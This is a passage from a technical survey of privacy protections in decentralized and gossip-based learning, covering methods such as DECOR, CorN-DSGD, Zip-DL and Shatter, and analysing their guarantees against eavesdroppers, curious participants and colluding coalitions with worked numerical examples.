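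Suppose an observer has five neighbours in a network of 100. All five send it their noisy values in the first round, so each incurs the full local privacy loss. The average loss is therefore at least 5% of the local loss, and close to 5% if everyone else loses almost nothing. In that case, a designer who reduces the noise until the average meets the target leaves each neighbour with a loss about 20 times the target, which the neighbours cannot tell from the published average.

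Cyffers and colleagues argue that people often trust those close to them more. A patient may trust the family doctor more than other doctors, and other doctors more than the staff of a regional agency. Weaker protection against neighbours makes sense if the network's links follow trust, as they might in a social network. Hospitals linked for their fast connections have no such reason to accept it, and would need to know the privacy loss for the worst pair.

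During training, the network can spread privacy loss more evenly by changing its links. When Cyffers and colleagues drew a new random network after each gradient step, with 2,000 and 4,000 participants, the privacy guarantee was better than local DP's for every pair of participants. This works because a participant who is a neighbour in one step is probably distant in the next. Changing links can't help with the first message of a single averaging run, which always goes directly to another participant.

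### More accurate accounting

Adding up losses message by message can also overstate the total. In the row of three, the pairwise formula gives hospital 1 a loss of 4/3 times the local loss, with 1 from its first message and 1/3 from the second. The true loss can't exceed the local loss, because both messages contain the same noisy value. An accurate total requires analyzing all the messages together.

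Bellet and colleagues do this with their equation for an observer's view, O = AG + BZ, and a matrix C such that A = BC. They use matrix factorization, a technique from training on a single server, where it helps to choose and analyse noise that is correlated over time. The privacy loss depends on the squared sensitivity, which measures how far one record can move what the observer sees, relative to the noise. It is at most

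max_π Σ_(s,t∈π) |(CᵀB⁺BC)_st|,

where π lists the rounds in which a record takes part. B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices that aren't square. The product B⁺B keeps only the combinations of noise that the observer can see and discards the rest. In the row of three, these include hospital 2's noise on its own, so the method correctly gives the full local loss.

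Bellet and colleagues applied this to decentralized gradient descent, in which participants add fresh noise in every round, and compared the results with the accounting from *Muffliato*. They tested random networks of 100 participants, the Florentine families, a Facebook network of 148 people, and 271 servers of PeerTube, a decentralized video platform. For participants one or two links apart, the older accounting had shown no improvement over local DP, while the new one reduced the loss by up to a factor of ten. At three or more links, the loss was at least 100 times smaller than under the older accounting. This is the Rényi loss, which is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise, so a hundredfold reduction lets participants get the same guarantee with about a tenth of the standard deviation.

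Better accounting shows that the existing noise protects people more than earlier proofs could establish, without changing what the observer sees. Participants can then use less noise. Koskela and Kulkarni's caveat about training under partial views also applies to these results.

Koskela and Kulkarni ask when ordinary gossip with independent noise can match central DP. For an outsider who watches one participant's values, they calculate that the squared sensitivity to another participant's data grows by between 1/n and 1 per round, depending on the network and the pair. If μ is the highest growth rate for any pair in their bound, the main part of the training error is of order dμ/(nε²). This equals the central rate when μ = 1/n and the local rate when μ = 1.

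They give a condition under which a pair has the central rate, and anyone who knows W can check it. In random networks of 50 participants with enough links, every pair they sampled met the condition. On a large ring, pairs closer together than about a sixth of its length fail it. In a ring of 600, those are the pairs within roughly 100 links of each other.

In their training test, 50 participants learned to recognise handwritten digits. At ε = 2, even a sparse network was practically as accurate as central DP. At ε = 0.3 it was less accurate, because the larger noise took too long to average out. The noise was set according to what an outsider can see. Their formal guarantee doesn't fully cover ordinary training.

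This outsider reads one participant's messages and tries to learn about another, but a curious neighbour receives messages directly from its target. The first message contains the target's gradient with only the target's own noise added. A network can therefore satisfy the condition for every pair and still reveal much more to a neighbour than central DP would allow.

### When the observer sees more than expected

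Privacy amplification depends on some messages staying hidden. As Cyffers and Bellet point out, network DP would become local DP if every participant could see all messages. An eavesdropper with the full transcript does see them all, whatever the shape of the network, and reads each participant's noisy value in the first message, before any mixing.

If participants have reduced their noise because of amplification, an eavesdropper can learn more than local DP would have allowed. Suppose the 100 people in the averaging example aim for the central error of 0.05, so each adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.48 instead of 4.84. Against someone who reads the first messages, ε is then about 10 instead of 1. An eavesdropper who targets one person needs to tap only a single link.

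Encrypted links prevent this, which is why Cyffers and Bellet assume secure channels. The amplified guarantee then depends on the encryption, whereas a local DP guarantee remains valid if the encryption fails. A network of hospitals with well-managed keys might reasonably accept that dependence to get a much more accurate model. It should still calculate what an eavesdropper would learn if a key leaked, because the guarantee for curious participants doesn't cover that case.

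Collusion reduces the gain more gradually. In a fixed network, a coalition that includes one of the target's neighbours receives the target's first message, so the target's privacy guarantee is no stronger than the local DP provided by its own noise. If each pair of participants is linked with probability q, the chance that at least one of c colluders is a neighbour is 1 − (1 − q)^c. With q = 5%, this is 5% for a single observer and 40% for ten colluders. Redrawing the network during training also helps, because the colluders are neighbours of the target in only some rounds.

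Once a coalition's members and their neighbours cover the whole network, amplification disappears for everyone. Cyffers and colleagues call it "meaningless" to expect guarantees against every coalition large enough to do this. They put the required size at order log n for random and exponential networks, but this can't be right when each participant has only about log n neighbours. If 2,048 participants have 11 neighbours each, a coalition needs at least 171 members to cover them all. Large coalitions may be less of a threat to the network as a whole than Cyffers and colleagues suggest, although one badly placed colluder is still enough to remove amplification for a particular target.

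### Improving local DP without trusting anyone

The lower bound rules out closing the gap between local and central DP, but it still allows a better choice of noise. In the standard method, each participant's noise is independent across rounds. Bellet and colleagues designed MAFALDA-SGD, an algorithm in which each participant correlates its own noise over time. The participant doesn't share this noise with anyone, unlike in methods where noise cancels between participants, so the guarantee holds even if everyone else colludes.

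A two-round example shows how correlating noise across rounds can help. Suppose a participant adds noise z₁ in the first round and z₂ − z₁/2 in the second, where z₁ and z₂ are independent with variance 1. Half of z₁ cancels in the sum of the two updates, leaving z₁/2 + z₂, which has a variance of 1.25 instead of the 2 that independent noise would leave. The correlation also helps an observer, who can add half of the first message to the second to cancel z₁. For a record that appears in only one of the rounds, this raises the squared sensitivity from 1 to at most 1.25. To compensate, the participant must increase the variance of all its noise by the same factor, which brings the variance of the sum to about 1.56, still 22% less than with independent noise.

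If the record appears in both rounds, the gain vanishes, because the squared sensitivity rises from 2 to 3.25. The best correlation therefore depends on how often each record appears and on how gossip spreads the noise. MAFALDA-SGD searches for a pattern that minimises the product of the squared sensitivity and the noise left in the models. To keep the search manageable, all participants use the same pattern, but each draws its own random numbers. Anyone who knows W and the training schedule can compute the pattern in advance, but the time needed grows with the cube of both the number of participants and the number of rounds.

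Bellet and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Housing data, which have 20,640 records with eight features each. A small neural network predicted house prices, and the participants were linked as in the Facebook network of 148 people. Because of memory limits, the researchers used each record 20 times, once every 19 steps. At a fixed ε, MAFALDA-SGD's test loss was 31% lower on average over the last 50 steps. At a fixed test loss of 0.75, it needed half the ε. Under the local rate of d/(nε²), halving ε without losing accuracy would otherwise take roughly four times as many participants, though that rate applies to simpler models than this one.

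Accuracy depends heavily on how the noise is correlated across rounds. AntiPGD, an earlier method developed for training on a single server, subtracts all of the previous round's noise in the next round, and its test loss on the Housing data never fell below 6. MAFALDA-SGD was also more accurate than the other private methods at recognising handwritten characters, where each participant had samples from ten different writers, and its relative advantage was largest at small ε. With 148 participants, however, the local and central rates differ by a factor of n = 148, so even a fourfold improvement would close only a small part of the gap for participants who want to hide their entire dataset from every possible observer.

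## Correlated noise from secrets shared between neighbours

Local DP greatly reduces accuracy because each participant must hide its data with its own noise alone. Allouah and colleagues reduce this loss in DECOR by giving neighbours shared noise that cancels when they average their messages, like the link secrets in the ring of five.

Bellet and colleagues avoided shared noise in MAFALDA-SGD because it would require participants to trust each other. The amount of trust DECOR requires depends on the observer and on the shape of the network.

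### One round of DECOR

Before training starts, each pair of neighbours exchanges a random seed over an encrypted link. Both generate their shared noise from it for the whole run, so they never have to send the noise itself. In each round, participant i clips its gradient to length C and adds two kinds of noise:

g̃_i = g_i + Σ_j v_ij + u_i.

The term v_ij is noise with variance τ² that i shares with its neighbour j, and j adds its negative, v_ji = −v_ij. The term u_i is independent noise that only i knows, with a smaller variance σ². Participant i then takes its gradient step with g̃_i, sends the resulting model to its neighbours and averages as usual. Participants draw new noise of both kinds in every round.

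Suppose the three hospitals in a row have the values 3, 6 and 12 and add no independent noise. A and B share the secret 50, which A adds and B subtracts. B and C share the secret 20, which C adds and B subtracts. The hospitals then send 53, −64 and 32. An eavesdropper who knows neither secret learns little except the total, which is still 21. After averaging, the hospitals hold 14, 7 and 0 instead of 4, 7 and 10. The noise has shifted A and C by 10 in opposite directions, but the mean is still 7, and further averaging will bring them back towards it.

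Only the independent noise hides the total. The independent noise in n messages adds up to a variance of nσ², so each participant needs only about 1/n of the variance that local DP would require.

### The loss in a single round

How well the shared noise hides individual values depends on the network's Laplacian matrix, L, which has each participant's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every linked pair and zeros elsewhere. The noise in the messages has covariance σ²I + τ²L. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, and the second smallest is the algebraic connectivity, a. This is 0 if the network is in separate pieces, and it tends to be larger when the network is harder to cut apart. With n participants, it equals n for a fully connected network, 1 for a star and 2(1 − cos(2π/n)) for a ring. On a ring, it falls from 0.15 with 16 participants to 0.004 with 100.

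Allouah and colleagues bound the Rényi loss of one round, divided by the parameter α. Against an eavesdropper who reads every message, it is at most

2C² · [1/(nσ²) + (1 − 1/n)/(σ² + aτ²)].

Against a curious participant who acts alone but also reads every message, it is at most

2C² · [1/((n − 1)σ²) + (1 − 1/(n − 1))/(σ² + a₁τ²)].

Here a₁ is the smallest algebraic connectivity that can remain after deleting one participant from the network.

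The two terms come from splitting a change in one participant's gradient into two parts. One part shifts the total, and only the independent noise hides it. The other changes the differences between participants, and both kinds of noise hide it. For this second part, the bound assumes the worst case, a change in the direction where the shared noise is weakest. The quantity a measures how strong the shared noise is in that direction.

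The table shows the bounds for 16 participants with C = 1, independent variance 1 and shared variance 100. With independent noise alone, the loss would be 2C²/σ² = 2.

| Network of 16 | a | Eavesdropper | a₁ | Curious participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.152 | 0.24 | 0.044 | 0.48 |
| Grid with joined edges | 2 | 0.134 | 1.66 | 0.145 |
| Fully connected | 16 | 0.126 | 15 | 0.135 |
| Star | 1 | 0.144 | 0 | 2 |

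After conversion to ordinary DP at δ = 10⁻⁵, one round on the ring has ε of at most 3.6 against the eavesdropper and 5.2 against the curious participant, compared with 11.6 for independent noise alone. The Rényi losses add up across rounds, so real training needs much larger noise variances.

The bounds can be loose, so Allouah and colleagues also provide a privacy accountant, a program that calculates the exact privacy loss of each round. The loss is 2C² divided by the smallest effective noise variance, the measure used for the ring of five. On the ring of 16, the loss is 0.150 against the eavesdropper and 0.211 against the curious participant. The bounds are much higher because they treat all differences as lying in the weakest direction. In a fully connected network all directions are equally strong, so the bounds are exact.

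### Subtracting the shared noise

When a curious participant subtracts the noise on its own links, the effect is the same as deleting that participant and its links from the network. On the ring of 16, this leaves a line of 15. The curious participant's two neighbours are at the ends of the line, and each has lost half of its shared noise. They have the full loss of 0.211, while the participant on the opposite side of the ring has a loss of only 0.157.

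In a star, deleting the central participant leaves no links. The centre shares a secret with every other participant, so if it is curious, it can subtract all the shared noise and leave each of them with only its independent noise. The same network protects well against an eavesdropper, with a bound of 0.144. The row of three hospitals is also vulnerable to a curious participant at its centre. If B is curious, it subtracts 50 from A's message and 20 from C's, and reads 3 and 12.

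To protect against a curious participant, Allouah and colleagues therefore require a 2-connected network, meaning one that stays connected after losing any one member. Against the eavesdropper, a connected network is enough. They believe the stronger condition is necessary, because a participant whose only neighbour is curious is protected only by its independent noise.

A participant whose only neighbour is curious can have a much weaker guarantee than the published one. Suppose 16 participants choose their noise by the paper's formulas so that the whole run has ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ against an eavesdropper. The ε for a participant whose only neighbour is curious is then about 12. With 100 participants it is about 39, because the formulas give each person even less independent noise.

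The condition is stricter than necessary in some networks. If a curious participant is the only connection between two groups of 50, removing it splits the network, but everyone else is still in a connected group of 50. In each group, 50 independent noise terms still hide the total, so doubling the independent variance would roughly restore the guarantee. The general bound doesn't reflect this because a₁ is 0, but the accountant calculates the guarantee correctly.

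Covering a curious participant on a 2-connected network mainly takes more shared noise. On the ring of 16, for a run of 1,000 rounds with C = 1, ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formulas give the following variances:

| Observer | Independent variance | Shared variance per link |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | 921 | 97,000 |
| One curious participant | 982 | 337,000 |
| Everyone else colluding (local DP) | 7,368 | none |

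Moving from the first row to the second raises the independent variance by only 7%. The shared variance rises about 3.5 times, but most of that noise cancels.

### Coalitions

The bound for q colluders replaces n with n − q, and a with the smallest algebraic connectivity that can remain after deleting q participants. The network must stay connected after any such deletion. A ring meets this condition only for q = 1. The grid of 16, where everyone has four neighbours, meets it for up to three colluders, and a fully connected network meets it for any number.

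On the ring, the effect of a pair of colluders depends heavily on where they are. With the variances from the example, the accountant gives these losses for the most exposed participant:

- Two neighbours leave a line of 14, with a loss of 0.22.
- Two participants on opposite sides leave two lines of seven, with a loss of 0.32.
- Two participants with exactly one person between them isolate that person, whose loss is 2.

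The coalition can always obtain the total for each remaining group, as in the result on separated groups by Li, Yu and colleagues. Here the total still contains independent noise, but this noise gives little protection in a small group.

The accountant finds the worst placement of q colluders by trying every possible group. This is easy for small networks, since there are only 560 groups of three among 16 participants, but there are about 75 million groups of five among 100. If members can guess which participants might collude, they could check only those groups, but the guarantee would then depend on the guess being right.

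For strongly convex problems, protecting against q colluders gives a squared error of order d/(n(n − q)ε²), where d is the number of parameters. If half of the participants may collude, the error is about twice the central DP error. If only one participant is honest, the error equals the local DP error. The colluders' independent noise still reduces accuracy, but it doesn't protect anyone from them.

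### Noise that takes time to cancel

The shared noise sums to zero over the network, so it doesn't directly move the average model. But it pushes the individual models apart, and participants compute their next gradients on those displaced models. On a ring with equal weights, the shared noise in each message starts with variance 2τ², and one round of averaging removes eight ninths of that variance. In a fully connected network with equal weights, one round removes all the shared noise.

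Allouah and colleagues prove that the effect of the remaining noise fades over a long run, so the error matches that of central DP on any connected network. This improves on *Muffliato*, whose guarantee on a ring was no better than local DP. They acknowledge that the shared noise slows training.

On a ring, the slowdown could be severe. A large ring needs more shared noise because its algebraic connectivity is low, and it also averages that noise away more slowly. In the paper's error bound, the shared-noise term falls below the central DP term only after a number of rounds of order n⁶. Leaving out constants that depend on the loss function, this is about 1,900 rounds for 16 participants and 100 million for 100. An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, so these figures don't show that DECOR would fail on a ring of 100. The claim that DECOR matches central DP describes the limit of a very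 long run, and participants on a large sparse network may stop well before reaching it.

### Experiments with 16 participants

Allouah and colleagues ran experiments with 16 participants on three networks, which were a ring, a grid with joined edges and a fully connected network. They compared DECOR with ordinary decentralized training that added either the small amount of noise sufficient for central DP or the large amount required for local DP. They tuned each method separately and repeated every run with four random seeds.

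The first two tasks were least-squares regression on synthetic data and logistic regression on the benchmark dataset a9a. In both, the privacy guarantee covered a participant's entire dataset. DECOR's training loss was about a tenth of the loss with local DP and close to the loss with central DP. On the least-squares task, it was closest to the central DP loss when ε was large.

The third task was recognising handwritten digits from MNIST with a small neural network. This was harder for local DP, so the guarantee covered only a single image. At the smallest ε, local DP was almost 10 percentage points less accurate than central DP. DECOR lost less than one point relative to central DP, even on the ring, so the slow cancellation there did little harm at this size.

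All of these experiments set the noise to protect against an eavesdropper. None tested the larger amount needed against a curious participant, let alone a coalition. With the variances in the earlier example, the privacy loss to a lone curious participant on the ring would be 40% higher than to the eavesdropper, and the loss to two well-placed colluders would be 13 times as high. The theory suggests that protecting against the lone participant would reduce accuracy only slightly on a 2-connected network of this size.

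A network that can encrypt seeds can usually encrypt its models too. If it does, DECOR's noise is most useful against curious participants. Against an eavesdropper, it is mainly a fallback in case the encryption fails, and an attacker who also breaks the encrypted seed exchange can remove all the shared noise.

### Getting more from the same noise

*Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DECOR algorithm but changes how its privacy loss is calculated. It expresses the guarantee as a limit on how low the two error rates can be in a hypothesis test, where an observer tries to tell which of two datasets the participants used. With normally distributed noise, telling the datasets apart is as hard as distinguishing two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means are μ apart, so a smaller μ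 means better privacy.

This avoids some of the slack in converting a Rényi loss to ε. If μ = 1 for a whole run and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Rényi conversion that Allouah and colleagues use gives ε = 5.3, while an exact calculation gives 4.4. Participants could therefore reach the same ε with noise whose standard deviation is about 15% smaller. Li, Su and colleagues repeated the a9a experiment with 16 participants on the ring and the grid, and got better results than the original DECOR accounting gave at every ε they tried.

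Some of that gain may come from a difference in constants. Their formula uses Δ for both the length to which participants clip gradients and the most that a gradient can change. But replacing one clipped gradient with another can change it by up to twice the clipping length, as Allouah and colleagues allow for. If the experiments use the formula as printed, μ is half what it should be. The formula also uses the Laplacian of the whole graph, but a guarantee against colluders has to use the graph that remains after deleting them.

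### Choosing the whole noise pattern

DECOR correlates noise only between neighbours and uses the same shared variance on every link. Rodio and colleagues drop both restrictions in CorN-DSGD, where the covariance matrix R of the n participants' noise can be any matrix that gives enough privacy. Independent noise corresponds to R = σ²I and DECOR to R = σ²I + τ²L. In a star of 16 participants, for example, DECOR leaves the noise of 210 of the 240 ordered pairs uncorrelated, because two outer participants never share a secret.

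CorN-DSGD picks the R that minimises Tr(WRWᵀ), the total noise variance left in the participants' models after one round of averaging. Every diagonal entry of R⁻¹ must be at most ε²/(16C²T ln(1/δ)), where T is the number of rounds. This optimisation problem is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. Rodio and colleagues solved it for networks of up to 100 participants.

In the row of three hospitals, the extra freedom allows noise that cancels completely in the first round. Suppose A and C both add a random number r and B subtracts 2r. With the usual weights, A computes two thirds of r minus one third of 2r, which is zero, and B and C also get zero. DECOR can't use this pattern by itself, because A and C share no secret.

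The pattern doesn't hide A and C well enough on its own, so the best R combines it with other noise. If every hospital must have an effective noise variance of at least 1, independent noise leaves a total variance of 1.44 after averaging. The best version of DECOR leaves 1.18, and a more general pattern can reduce this to about 1.10.

However, this measure covers only one round of averaging. In the example, the pattern that leaves 1.10 puts about 1.8 times the minimum noise allowed by the privacy requirement into the network-wide average. Further rounds shrink the rest of the noise but not this part, so a long run might do better with a pattern that leaves more noise at first but less in the average.

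Rodio and colleagues tested the optimised noise by training models with 20 participants for 5,000 rounds on random networks, using an artificial optimisation problem and the a9a and MNIST datasets. CorN-DSGD beat DECOR at every level of connectivity they report except in the fully connected network, where the two were nearly equal. The advantage was largest in sparse networks, where few participants share a link. As in DECOR's experiments, the only adversary was an eavesdropper.

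### One seed or many

The basic version of CorN-DSGD, with its single common seed, takes no extra communication during training but covers only outsiders.

As the algorithm is written, even the independent part of the noise comes from the common seed, so a curious participant can subtract all the noise from a neighbour's message. The extension for curious participants assumes that participants draw the independent part privately, but that part alone is much too small to protect anyone. One careless or compromised participant could also expose the whole network to an eavesdropper by leaking the seed. In DECOR, a participant can leak only the seeds it shares with its neighbours.

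To protect against curious participants, Rodio and colleagues use several seeds and give each to a different group. The noise from the seeds that a coalition doesn't hold, together with the independent noise, must be enough to protect everyone outside the coalition. The optimisation adds this constraint for every coalition of up to q members. If each group is a pair of neighbours sharing one seed, the scheme reduces to DECOR.

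The groups have to overlap to protect participants from members of their own group. If each participant belongs to only one group, every other member of that group knows the seed behind all of the participant's shared noise, so the noise protects the participant only from outsiders and other groups. One way to protect against any single curious participant is to create n seeds, one for each participant, and give each seed to everyone except that participant. Each participant then lacks exactly one seed, and the noise from that seed protects everyone else from them.

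The table shows the loss of accuracy for 16 participants in a fully connected network, where the shared noise is very large but cancels completely. Every participant must have an effective noise variance of 16 against the stated observer. The squared error of the average is proportional to the value in the last column.

| Observer | Who shares a seed | Independent variance per participant |
|---|---|---|
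| Outsiders only | all 16 | 1 |
| Any one participant | everyone except one, in 16 combinations | 1.07 |
| Any 8 colluders | every pair | 2 |
| Outsiders and members of other groups | four separate groups of four | 4 |
| All 15 others | nobody | 16 |

Protecting against one curious participant takes little independent noise here. Separate groups need almost four times as much independent noise as the overlapping groups and still leave members exposed to each other. Rodio and colleagues calculate the remaining noise for different numbers of seeds, from a single seed to one per participant, when all the noise is independent.

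Overlapping groups have greater drawbacks in a sparse network. Each seed has to produce enough noise to protect against the participant who lacks it, and the noise from all the seeds adds up before averaging removes it. Participants who aren't neighbours also need a secure way to exchange seeds. Withholding one seed from each possible coalition of three, instead of from each single participant, would take 560 seeds for 16 participants.

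### Hiding the parts of the noise from insiders

Shared noise can also come close to the accuracy of central DP under pure DP, where δ is zero. *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* (Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues, 2026) proves this for n people who each send one noisy number to a curious server that computes the sum. The server reads every message, much like an eavesdropper on a single round. Suitably correlated noise can bring the error of the sum as close as desired to the best possible under central DP, and no correlated noise can do better than that optimum.

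Pure DP requires a different construction because normally distributed noise can't satisfy it. The total of everyone's noise follows a staircase distribution, whose density falls in steps and which is known to be optimal for a single number. The differences between people's noise follow a much wider distribution, so they hide the individual values, but they cancel in the sum. In a simulation with two people, the error came close to the theoretical minimum.

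The guarantee still holds if the server knows everyone else's data and the total noise that each of them added. DP already allows for an observer who may know everyone else's data. Such an observer can subtract each person's value from their message to get the total noise they added, so being told these totals gives it no new information. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the advantage that insiders have in DECOR.

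A curious participant in DECOR has an advantage over the eavesdropper because it knows how much of its noise came from each link. If it knew only its total, the guarantee would be the same against both. On the ring of 16, the privacy loss would stay at 0.150 even if 15 participants colluded against the last one, instead of rising to 2. A trusted dealer could arrange this by drawing all the noise and giving each participant only its own total, but then everyone's privacy would depend on the dealer.

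Pathegama and colleagues leave open how participants could generate such noise securely and efficiently without a dealer, but suggest building on secure aggregation. Pairwise noise like DECOR's doesn't directly produce their staircase distribution, because the total noise can't generally be written as a sum of independent contributions.

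## Noise and splitting that a participant undoes by itself

DECOR and CorN-DSGD rely on shared secrets, so at least one other participant can always subtract part of the noise. A participant can avoid this by generating its noise alone and removing it later, or by splitting its data so that no single message contains all of it. The average stays exact or nearly exact. But the protection usually requires that some information stay hidden from the observer, often just the messages on one link.

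### Adding noise and subtracting it later

In this kind of gossip averaging, participant i sends m_i(k) = x_i(k) + w_i(k) in round k, where x_i(k) is its current value and w_i(k) is noise that only it knows. Manitara and Hadjicostis (2013) proposed that participants choose these offsets so that each participant's own offsets sum to zero, which leaves the final average unchanged. Mo and Murray, in *Privacy Preserving Average Consensus*, use noise that fades:

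w_i(0) = v_i(0), and afterwards w_i(k) = φᵏ v_i(k) − φᵏ⁻¹ v_i(k−1).

Each v_i(k) is a fresh random number, and φ is between 0 and 1. In each round, the participant subtracts the noise left from the previous round and adds a smaller amount of new noise. After round k, the noise terms add up to φᵏ v_i(k), which approaches zero.

To remove this noise, an observer needs the messages of the target and all the target's neighbours. It can then keep the same running total that the eavesdropper used to defeat such protocols. The target's starting value stays hidden if at least one neighbour's messages don't reach the observer. In the row of three hospitals, B receives everything that goes into A's average, so it can recover A's value of 3. In the ring of five, participant 1 can't recover participant 2's value alone because it never sees participant 3's messages, but participants 1 and 3 can recover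 it together.

The noise does help against hospital A, at the end of the row. In ordinary gossip, A could calculate C's value exactly. Now it can't separate C's contribution from B's noise, and can learn exactly only the total of 18 for B and C. Any exact protocol must reveal that total, and Mo and Murray call their algorithm optimal because it reveals nothing more. But A can still estimate both values closely if the noise is small. If B's first message is 6 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, A knows B's value to within about 1, and therefore C's as well.

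### Keeping part of the value hidden

In state decomposition, a participant splits its value into two parts whose average is the original value. It exchanges the visible part with its neighbours and never sends the hidden part. Hospital A, with a value of 3, might choose −5 at random as the visible part, which makes the hidden part 11. In each round, the visible part mixes with the neighbours' visible parts and with A's hidden part. Both parts converge to the network's average of 7.

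If A's only neighbour is B, B can work backwards from the result to A's value. Suppose A's two parts end with a total of 14, and exchanges with B have added 8 to that total. The parts must have started with a total of 6, so A's value was half of that, 3. B doesn't need to know how A split its value. If A had another neighbour whose exchanges B couldn't see, B couldn't do this calculation.

In Chen and colleagues' version for one-way links, the random weights can be negative in the first round, so a message reveals little about the size of the value behind it. But anyone who reads all of a participant's incoming and outgoing messages can still add them up.

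*Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (Bayram, Belabbas and Başar, 2026) uses a related method without a hidden part. In this variant of push-sum, a participant multiplies its two numbers by independent random weights for the first K rounds, so a neighbour can't get the starting value by dividing one number by the other. The guarantee covers curious participants who don't collude and requires the target to have at least two neighbours.

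An eavesdropper who reads every message could still recover the starting value. The second number starts at 1, so the eavesdropper can track it by subtracting what the participant sends and adding what the participant receives. After round K, the participant uses the same weights for both numbers, so the eavesdropper can compute their ratio from the messages. It can then multiply that ratio by the tracked second number to get the first number, and reverse the earlier transfers to get the first number's starting value. The protocol would therefore need encrypted links, at least during the first K rounds.

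For a participant with only one neighbour, Bayram and colleagues suggest adding a fictitious participant that holds a slightly altered copy of the real participant's record and exchanges messages with both the real participant and the neighbour. But the neighbour can still work out the total for the pair, and because the two records are almost identical, half of that total is probably close to the real value.

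### Masks for values that keep changing

Some networks track the average of changing values, such as the charge of several batteries. Maithripala and Lin (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Average Consensus by Masking Reference Signals*, protect each participant's signal with a constant mask. Unlike in the methods above, neighbours have to cooperate, but only once. Before the run, participant i sends each neighbour j a random number η_ij over an encrypted link and receives η_ji in return. Its mask is

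m_i = Σ_j (η_ji − η_ij).

As with DECOR's shared noise, the masks sum to zero. The participants then run the ordinary algorithm on the masked signals without encryption. The algorithm tracks the average as quickly and accurately as it does without masks.

The proof covers both an eavesdropper on every link and a coalition of participants. The eavesdropper knows none of the masks. A coalition knows the random numbers on its own links, so the target needs at least one honest neighbour to stay protected. In a simulated ring of six, participant 1 had a mask of 14.85. Participant 2 knew that 6.55 of this came from their shared link, but did not know the remaining 8.3. If participants 2 and 6 had colluded, they could have removed the whole mask.

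The guarantee is limited because a constant mask hides only the level of a signal, and an observer can still see every rise and fall exactly. The proof shows that the observations are compatible with any starting level, but some levels can still be more plausible than others. For example, the simulated signals were sine waves centred on zero, so an attacker who knew this could average the masked signal over a full cycle to get the mask, then subtract it. A constant mask would be even less useful in model training, where comparing messages from different rounds would cancel it.

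### Different noise for each neighbour

*Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2024) presents Zip-DL, which cancels its noise within a single round. Each participant prepares a separate noisy copy of its model for every neighbour and one for itself. If the copies are weighted equally, it draws random noise for each copy and subtracts the mean of the draws, so the noise across the copies sums to zero; with other weights, the weighted sum is zero. The noise therefore never affects the network's average model, and participants don't have to coordinate it.

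If a participant sent every copy instead of keeping one, an observer could add them up and get the exact model. With one copy missing, some noise remains. The table shows how much remains for a participant with six neighbours when an observer averages the copies it has read, with equal weights. One copy has a noise level (standard deviation) of 1.

| Copies read | Noise left with Zip-DL | Noise left if each copy had independent noise |
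|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Rodio and colleagues argue that zero-sum noise works well against curious neighbours but not against eavesdroppers, and they cite Zip-DL as an example without testing it. Their closest supporting argument is that privacy fails if some combination of the noise terms cancels completely. Their claim about eavesdroppers is too strong for Zip-DL in a single round, because a sixth of the noise remains even for an eavesdropper on all six links.

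In plain averaging, the eavesdropper can track everything a participant sends and receives, as it can in push-sum. Each round gives it another estimate of the participant's starting value, with fresh noise. Averaging these estimates over 100 rounds reduces the noise to about a sixtieth of that in one copy. In training, the same method gives the total of a participant's gradient steps over any number of rounds, with about a quarter of the noise in one copy.

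But six colluding neighbours have the same messages as this eavesdropper and can do the same calculations. An outsider who taps only one link learns no more than the neighbour at the other end. How much an observer learns depends on how many of the copies it reads, whether or not it takes part in the training.

Zip-DL's formal guarantee doesn't fully reflect this. Biswas and colleagues extend it to coalitions by adding up the separate privacy losses from each message, which ignores how the noise in different copies cancels. If all six neighbours collude, the actual Rényi loss in one round of averaging is six times that sum. For training, a factor in their bound at least doubles every round, so the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

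The experiments used 128 participants, each with six neighbours, who trained on CIFAR-10 images. Most participants had images from only two of the ten categories. In a linkability attack, the observer had everyone's training data and tried to tell whose data had produced a given model. At one noise level, Zip-DL lowered the attack's success rate by 52 percentage points and the models' accuracy by four. It also gave a better trade-off than *Muffliato*, which averages ten times between gradient steps and needed 10.5 times as much communication to reach 50% accuracy at a similar level of protection. The attacks examined transmitted models one at a time and did not combine the copies sent to different neighbours, although an eavesdropper or a coalition would gain the most by combining them.

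### Sending a model in pieces

Shatter splits each participant's model instead of adding noise. Biswas and colleagues designed it after finding that neighbours could reconstruct each other's photographs from complete models. Each participant runs k virtual nodes, small programs on remote machines that send and receive messages for it. The participant divides its parameters at random into k equal pieces and gives one to each virtual node. Every virtual node sends its piece to r others, and the connections change each round. Recipients can identify the virtual node that sent a piece but not the participant behind it.

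All the parameters still reach other participants, so training doesn't suffer as it does when participants send only part of their models. Sending only a random eighth of the parameters lowered accuracy by 16.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10. With Shatter, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.3% at k = 16, probably because the pieces mix more widely. Routing the pieces through virtual nodes increases communication volume by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

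| CIFAR-10 result | Complete models | Shatter, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, median AUC | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Linkability attack, success rate | 36.5% | 2.5% |

With 16 virtual nodes, the photographs an attacker reconstructed no longer showed anything recognisable. For the other two attacks, the observer filled in the missing parameters with those of the average model from the previous round.

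These gains come from splitting up the information each observer receives, rather than from sending much less of it. With 100 participants, k = 8 and r = 8, an observer receives on average about 8% of another participant's parameters per round. Without Shatter, it would receive about the same amount on average, but as the complete model in about 8% of rounds. With Shatter, the chance of getting all eight pieces in one round is about one in a billion, and the observer doesn't know which pieces belong together.

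Some pieces may also be sensitive by themselves. Suppose the model begins with a fully connected layer, a piece contains a neuron's bias and a sixteenth of its weights, and only one record activated that neuron. The division attack that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use would then recover a sixteenth of the values in that record. In a hospital's records, one of those values could be a diagnosis. Shatter's theoretical analysis doesn't rule this out, because it limits what the received parameters reveal about the missing ones, not what they reveal about the training data.

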